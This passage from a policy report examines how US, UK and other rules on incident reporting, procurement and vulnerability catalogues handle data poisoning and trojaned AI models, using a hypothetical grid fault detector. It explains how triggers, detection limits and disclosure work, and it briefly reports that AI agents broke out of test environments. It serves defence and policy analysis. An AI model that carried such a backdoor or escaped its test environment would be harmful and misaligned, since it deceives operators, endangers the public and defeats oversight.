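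The utility must report a missed fault that investigators later trace to a trojan in the model, provided the effect was serious enough. A live line across a road would surely qualify, but a brief voltage drop probably would not. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the utility reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred, so on a plain reading it would still have to report even if the investigation took two years.

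| Event | Feeder model | Transmission version |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data found before training | No report, unless the utility's own systems suffered a substantial loss of integrity or confidentiality | Same |
| Trojan found in the working model, no harm yet | Arguable | Probably reportable |
| Missed fault later traced to a trojan | Reportable if the effect was serious | Probably reportable even if the effect was small |

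The vendor may also have to report, because the proposal covers makers of electrical equipment and larger companies in the information technology sector. In CISA's example, a ransomware attack on a hospital's records supplier leaves the hospital unable to operate, and both would report if both are covered. A vendor that detected an intruder in its training data could therefore have to report long before any customer noticed a missed fault.

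### Incidents that look like model error

All this depends on somebody suspecting an attack. CISA would require a report once a company reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority, even if the company is not certain of the cause. An engineer who attributes a missed fault to the model's usual 4% error rate has no such belief, so the 72-hour reporting period does not start.

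Many commenters on CISA's plans wanted "reasonable belief" to mean a confirmed incident. That standard would suit ransomware, which a company can confirm within hours, but it could delay the report of a trojan indefinitely, because scanner alarms are often false and no test can establish that a model is clean.

A rough calculation shows how little a reporting duty can do by itself. Suppose engineers notice 90% of the faults that a trojan hides, suspect tampering in 20% of those, still have the old data and model versions in half of the suspicious cases, and find the trojan in half of the investigations that get that far:

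```
0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
```

Under these invented figures, the utility would learn of a reportable attack 4.5% of the time. Perfect compliance with a reporting rule would not raise that rate, but requiring operators to keep the training data and every model version would double it to 9%.

The CIRCIA proposal's section on preserving data and records is an obvious place for a rule on keeping models and their training data. Few commenters discussed the section, and only one, the security company Sophos, suggested what companies should keep: logs, messages exchanged with attackers, traces of their methods, ransom data and the contact details of those who helped respond. These records would be of little use in investigating a suspected trojan without the model and its training data.

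Other reporting rules have the same problem. CIP-008 applies to grid operators, and in the EU, NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's article on serious incidents impose reporting duties. Whatever the deadline, a company won't report an event under any of these rules if it has recorded the event as model error.

### Does the integrity wording already cover it?

CIRCIA arguably doesn't need to mention AI. CISA uses NIST's definition of integrity, which covers both improper modification of information and its authenticity, and model weights are information on an information system. The proposal also deliberately makes the attacker's method irrelevant in nearly all cases, so that CISA hears about methods it doesn't yet know. A list of named attacks would soon be out of date and might suggest that unlisted attacks were exempt.

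This reading of the text is mostly right. The weak point, as in the general security standards, is a model that was already corrupted when it arrived. Even then, a missed fault with serious consequences would count because of its safety impact. The rule gets the grade "reached by general wording". Adding "data poisoning" to it would change few outcomes, because the wording matters only once someone has found the corruption.

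A duty to report a trojan as soon as someone finds it, whether or not it has caused harm, would matter, but CISA probably can't create one. CISA reads the statute as allowing it to raise the threshold for reporting but not to go below the impacts that Congress listed, and Congress left out incidents that only threaten harm. The final rule could therefore be narrower than the proposal, as many commenters asked, but is unlikely to be broader.

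A company can voluntarily report a trojan using the form that CISA revised on 9 November. The form has new questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A labelling contractor who poisoned the vendor's data would be an insider, but a poisoned public dataset doesn't fit any of the four categories well. This matters because CISA wants to use the answers to connect incidents that look unrelated.

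### CVE identifiers for models and data

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can request an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains with CISA's backing. Each flaw gets a number and a description, so that users and vendors know they are talking about the same one.

Several rules described earlier, such as the vulnerability clause in CIP-013, depend on somebody keeping such a list. If no list includes the trojaned component in the feeder model, the vendor can honestly comply with these rules.

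Corrupted models and datasets appear to fall outside the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that poisoned training data may look like a vulnerability but doesn't meet the CVE definition, which requires a weakness in a product. It would assign identifiers to flaws in the software around the model instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* regards this exclusion as a blind spot. It says the CVE Program has dealt only with vulnerabilities, which leaves out malicious components such as trojaned models and poisoned datasets, and it calls for a catalogue and identification system for AI.

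Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, set out to sort the AI-related CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into AI supply chain flaws, adversarial AI and everything else. A bug that lets a model file run hidden code when a program loads it can get a CVE number because it is an ordinary software flaw, but a trojan in the file's weights apparently can't.

NVIDIA's position makes sense for many AI failures, but less so for trojaned models. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* points out that vulnerability classification assumes a clear root cause, steps to reproduce the problem, known affected versions and a vendor responsible for a fix. A chatbot that sometimes follows instructions hidden in a web page meets few of these conditions, while a trojaned model meets most of them. Once investigators know the trigger, anyone with the file can reproduce the behaviour, and the affected version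 is a set of weights identifiable by its hash, although a fix is missing. This is a reason to list trojaned models in the CVE catalogue or a separate one, even if most other AI failures are left out.

### Severity, patches and the danger of publishing a trigger

A severity score for the trojaned component would be hard to interpret. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) on flaws found by AI stressed that priorities should depend on exploitability, exposure and the organisation's circumstances. These vary enormously between users of the same component. In the feeder model, the trojan could leave a live line on a road. On a feeder with a good overcurrent relay it might do very little, and in a program that sorts maintenance reports it might never be triggered. A single score would be wrong for most users, so an entry should at least describe what the attacker can make the model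 do and what access that takes.

A patch may also be unavailable, because attempts to remove a trojan are unreliable and retraining takes time. The sensible advice in an entry would often be to withdraw the model and rely on the relay until the vendor has built a new model from a different component.

Finding every affected product is difficult too. The vendor fine-tuned the component, so the hash of the feeder model no longer matches the one in the entry. The utility would need the vendor's bill of materials to see the connection.

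Operators need a trojan's trigger to search their old recordings for attacks, but publishing it would tell other attackers how to make the model fail, possibly months before a replacement was ready. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the identity of the corrupted component immediately and give the trigger only to operators and vendors who have that component in their products. That requires a trusted channel between competitors and across industries.

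### Sharing centres and the 2015 law

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres already exist for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. In February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), CISA's Nick Andersen described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

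IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing centres to share information about AI threats. Their members trust them, and a water engineer will judge a warning about tank levels better than an AI specialist will. But the same trojaned component could be in a fault detector, a pump monitor and a hospital scanner, and three sectors might each see one odd error. Someone has to connect these errors. A shared list of corrupted models would let the centres do most of that without a new organisation.

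The newest federal scheme, Gold Eagle, addresses software flaws rather than trojans or data poisoning in models. The White House (2026) announced this clearinghouse in July to coordinate the checking and patching of flaws. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participation is voluntary and the aim is to manage the growing number of flaws that AI discovers. Gold Eagle could probably pass on a warning about a model, but its main product is patches.

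On 12 November, the President's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force is focused on attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI, such as a trojan in a fault detector, but the developer standards could still cover trojans if the drafters define a safety incident broadly. Some evidence suggests that developers need a reporting deadline. CNA reports that OpenAI and others often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after outside researchers had found out.

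A more immediate problem for voluntary sharing is that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The Act protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on it. A vendor that discovered a trojan after that date would face a larger legal risk in warning its competitors, and its lawyers might well advise it to tell only its own customers.

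## Proposed and enacted duties outside the European Union

Congress has addressed data poisoning in a statute, but only for AI that the Pentagon acquires. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that sets defence policy each year, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the department's AI and then change the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it.

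### The defence authorisation acts

The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", as well as insider threats and adversarial tampering. Its definition of the technology includes model weights, the data used in development and the software that evaluates the system, so a contractor couldn't argue, as a utility might under IEC 62443, that training recordings fall outside the rule. According to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department must also add the framework to its certification programme for contractors, which would let assessors check contractors against it.

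If a military base with its own power network bought the feeder model, the vendor would be a covered contractor, and the department could make it list every training dataset and pre-trained component. The list would help investigators later, but it would not reveal the trojan. The framework might not require even this list for a fault detector, because Congress told the Secretary to give priority to the most capable AI systems and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect the department will favour speed. They quote a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth puts the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment".

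Section 1513 gets the grade "named" because no checkable requirement exists yet. Congress set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update, but none for the framework itself.

Two neighbouring sections add little protection for a fault detector. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days. The section lists model tampering and supply-chain attacks but not data poisoning, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* places it there. Section 1533 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A fault detector at one base would almost certainly have fewer users.

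Next year's act could instead make trojans harder to detect. The House Armed Services Committee's text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's central platforms within 30 days of public release. The process would include adversarial testing, a supply-chain risk assessment and a registry of versions. Thirty days is enough to review a vendor's documents, but probably not to adapt a trojan detector to an unfamiliar model.

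The House version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill includes an AI incident reporting programme. It passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

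The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, has the most specific wording on these attacks. Its definition of an incident includes poisoning of training data, saved model versions and update mechanisms, as well as the discovery of a backdoor that could permit misuse, even if nobody has used it. The definition would therefore cover a trojan found before it does harm, which is the hardest case under the CIRCIA proposal. But the bill covers only contractors that supply "frontier" models, meaning large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates, so it would not apply to the feeder model's vendor.

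### Executive action and the sector assessments

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the US federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess the risks of AI in that sector within 90 days and to update the assessment every year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined the first round of assessments. Its report, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), compared 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, with six steps the GAO considers basic.

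| Step | Assessments that completed it | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two left out parts, such as their sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one estimated how likely an event was |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify remedies | 16 of 17 | One did not address this step |
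| Match remedies to risks | 0 of 17 | Seven did so in part and ten not at all |

One assessment proposed tracking the data sources that feed AI models to make sure nobody had compromised them. This is close to a provenance rule for training data. GAO did not say which sector the assessment came from, because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

The agencies blamed the short deadline, and most had followed a template from the Department of Homeland Security that did not cover likelihood. The department agreed to correct its guidance by 31 March 2025. In February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, with a new target of 31 March 2027, because the administration had paused a related infrastructure policy for review.

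GAO is right that an agency needs some idea of likelihood to set priorities. But nobody has a count of poisoning attacks, so any figure would be largely a guess, and NERC's roadmap shows how a low guess can push the risk to the bottom of a list. An agency doesn't need a figure to match remedies to risks. It could already pair the risk of a poisoned public dataset with source records, and the risk of a trojaned component with an independent relay. Even a perfect assessment would not have stopped the feeder model, however, because the order placed duties on agencies but none on the utility or its vendor.

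The AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that AI in safety-critical uses should be secure by design and able to detect shifts in performance and warn of malicious activity such as data poisoning. The plan is a policy document and does not bind private companies. Monitoring for performance shifts would also miss the trojan in the feeder model, because the model's performance does not shift until somebody supplies the trigger. Later executive action has concentrated on adopting AI quickly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they can rapidly adopt the most advanced models, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

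### Montana's act and the attempts to override state laws

Montana has a law specifically on AI that controls critical infrastructure. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires the deployer, which would be the utility, to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, among other guidance. The governor signed the act in April 2025, and it took effect immediately.

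The utility has to develop this policy only "after deploying the system", when the trojan would already be in place. The duty also applies only if the AI controls the facility at least in part. It therefore covers the few feeders where the model opens a switch, but probably not those where it only reports to the control room. NIST's framework mentions data poisoning as a common security concern, so a careful utility might include it in the policy. But the act covers the attack only through general wording, so a utility could leave it out and still call its policy reasonable.

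According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the original bill also required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. With it, the utility could have disconnected the model at once after someone discovered the trojan, but nobody would have had a reason to do so before then.

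Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. The Senate blocked one attempt in July 2025, and negotiators left another out of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, as MeriTalk reported. President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defence act might include another attempt.

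The most recent proposal is narrower. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably makes a broad override less likely.

Losing Montana's act would make little difference to the feeder model. But a federal ban on state AI regulation could do harm if it made no exception for utility regulation. A state commission might then be unable to require training records for the feeder model, and no federal regulator could require them instead, because states regulate local distribution networks and FERC does not.

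### The United Kingdom and other countries

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would come closer to regulating the vendor than any of the American measures. As introduced in November 2025, it would update the 2018 network security regulations, which already cover large electricity distributors. Regulators could designate a supplier as critical if an incident affecting it could seriously disrupt an essential service and have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Designated suppliers would have their own security duties.

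The Bill doesn't mention poisoning or trojans, so it covers them only through general wording. A vendor that supplied fault detectors to most of the country's distributors might qualify for designation, but one with two customers would not. Even a designated vendor could satisfy a regulator with access controls and signed updates while the component it built on contained a trojan. The power to designate suppliers would still be valuable, because it would let a regulator question the company that knows about the training data.

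| Measure | Who has duties | Coverage of the attacks | The feeder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025 | Designated operators in federally regulated sectors, such as nuclear power and interprovincial pipelines | General wording on supply-chain risk | Not reached, since provinces regulate local distribution |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Owners and operators, including electricity networks with at least 100,000 customers | General wording on cyber and supply-chain hazards | A large utility must manage the risk, but a questionnaire to the vendor may be enough |
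| Singapore: guidelines on securing AI systems, October 2024 | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Named | The utility may follow the advice or ignore it |
| China: 2024 security requirements for generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Checks on data sources, aimed mainly at unlawful content | Not reached |

China requires developers to reject a data source if more than 5% of it is unlawful or harmful content, a threshold that an inspector can check. This limit may be sensible for offensive text, but it would be far too loose for poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training text.

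### Shared vetting and earlier provenance checks

Several expert proposals deal with problems that the laws do not cover, such as the lack of staff at small utilities. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in June 2024 with officials, researchers and companies from five sectors. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) summarises the results. Microsoft, which sells AI to many such companies, paid for the workshop and the report.

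One participant described responsibility for AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to each other, and the report recommends that each company assign it clearly. If the utility made one person responsible, that person would at least have to ask who had examined the training data, though this alone would not reveal the trojan.

Crichton and colleagues also recommend mutual assistance, in which companies lend each other staff and vet products together. This may be their most useful idea for the feeder model. Fifty small utilities that shared one technical team could question the vendor properly and run tests that none could afford alone. They could also compare unexplained errors, which might show that the model missed similar faults in different towns. The team could still approve the trojaned model, since nobody has a reliable test for trojans. The workshop's other recommendations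 include retraining existing staff, joint guidance on NIST's AI and cybersecurity frameworks, and a central body that analyses AI safety and security problems from every sector.

Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* recommends that governments treat public datasets, model repositories and cloud platforms as part of their national security attack surface. It also recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity controls while developers are creating a dataset or model, rather than waiting until deployment. Most of the rules leave out the organisation that trained the feeder model's starting component, but this requirement would cover it. Records would improve, though an accurate record can still describe a poisoned dataset. A government would also struggle to enforce the requirement if that organisation was abroad or was a group of volunteers.

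He also recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will succeed and run exercises in which AI gives plausible but wrong answers, so that staff learn when to stop trusting it. For example, a utility could simulate a fault detector reporting "no fault" while customers call about a fallen line. Operators who had practised this would probably send a crew sooner, which would reduce the damage even though the trojan remained in the model.

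### The bright line between generative AI and machine learning

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a rule that regulators could adopt almost as written. The briefing comes from a group of equipment suppliers and other specialists. ISA helped bring the group together to support research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, but the briefing is not an official ISA position.

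The group wants to bar generative AI, such as language models, from acting on its own in the most critical systems, including reactor safety systems and the control systems that NERC rates as high impact. There, generative AI could advise a human, the "command broker", who would decide. Conventional machine learning, which includes the feeder model, could act on its own at every level of criticality.

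The reasoning comes from the nuclear industry in the 1990s, when engineers wanted to replace analogue circuits with software. The programs were too long for formal methods, which prove mathematically that software does only what its designers intended. The briefing mentions 20,000 lines of code as one suggested limit. For some systems whose failure would be extremely serious, engineers therefore surrounded the complex device with a simple logic device that they could test completely. The group argues that machine learning is testable because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI, by contrast, can answer the same question differently each time.

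That difference, though real, does not protect against trojans. The feeder model is deterministic, and it reports "no fault" every time it receives the same triggered recording. From repeatable answers, engineers can learn how a model handles the inputs they have tried, but very little about how it handles a trigger they haven't. The rule would therefore let the trojaned model control a switch without a human, even in the most critical systems. The group recommends red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, but it describes this as relying on a library of known manipulations, which would not include a new trigger.

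In one of the briefing's fictional cases, an operator relies on a machine-learning forecast to set a limit for charging electric cars. The forecast is wrong, the feeder overloads, and the area loses power. Investigators conclude that automatic checks against live grid readings would have warned the operator sooner. Those checks could also help against trojaned forecasts like those Chen and colleagues simulated, unless the attacker also falsified the live readings.

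A better line would separate functions that have an independent conventional backup from those that don't, whatever kind of AI performs them. The simple logic device from the nuclear plants and the overcurrent relay on the feeder are both such backups.

### Mandates or waiting

The economic case for mandates is that a utility bears only part of the damage from a bad model. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 1,000 leads to a successful attack costing $50 million, that the utility bears $5 million of that, and that some check would halve the risk.

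```
benefit to everyone:     0.5 × 0.001 × $50,000,000 = $25,000
benefit to the utility:  0.5 × 0.001 × $5,000,000  =  $2,500
```

If the check costs $20,000, it is worth doing for society, but a utility that considers only its own losses will skip it. The utility also can't tell a careful vendor from a careless one.

The result depends heavily on the attack rate, which nobody knows. At one attack per 100,000 models, the benefit to everyone falls to $250, and waiting looks sensible. But if the vendor checks the model once and sells it to 200 utilities, the check costs $100 per utility and is worthwhile even at this lower rate.

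*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that sector regulations typically apply only to owners and operators, while suppliers sell the same equipment to every sector and few sectors have a regulator. This is a good argument for placing duties on vendors, because those duties would also protect plants that no regulator supervises. Suppliers also have a reason to accept some rules, since they believe the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest.

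Large buyers can use procurement rules to achieve some of what a general law would. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues that such rules give vendors a market incentive to guard against training-data poisoning. The Pentagon is big enough for this to work, but a rural cooperative is not, and it benefits only if the vendor keeps the same records for all its customers.

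The best argument for waiting is that the calculation assumes an effective test, and no one has shown that any test halves the risk of a trojan in a model like the feeder model. A compulsory test might therefore cost $20,000 and achieve nothing. This is a strong objection to requiring trojan tests now, but a much weaker one to a duty to keep training records.

Small utilities are harder to regulate. If every operator had to hire a specialist, a small waterworks might give up a good leak detector, and the extra leaks could easily do more harm than a rare trojan. Exempting small operators would avoid this but leave them exposed to attack. Placing the duty on vendors would avoid most of the problem, though vendors would pass on some of the cost and a few might stop selling to small customers.

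Rules can also become outdated, especially if they name a particular scanner. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress set detailed rules on autonomous weapons to expire after one or two years, to force a review. A regulator could do the same with a trojan-testing requirement and make the record-keeping duty permanent. Those who prefer to wait should also accept a deadline. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security agreed to correct a risk template within months, but its current target date is two years after the original one.
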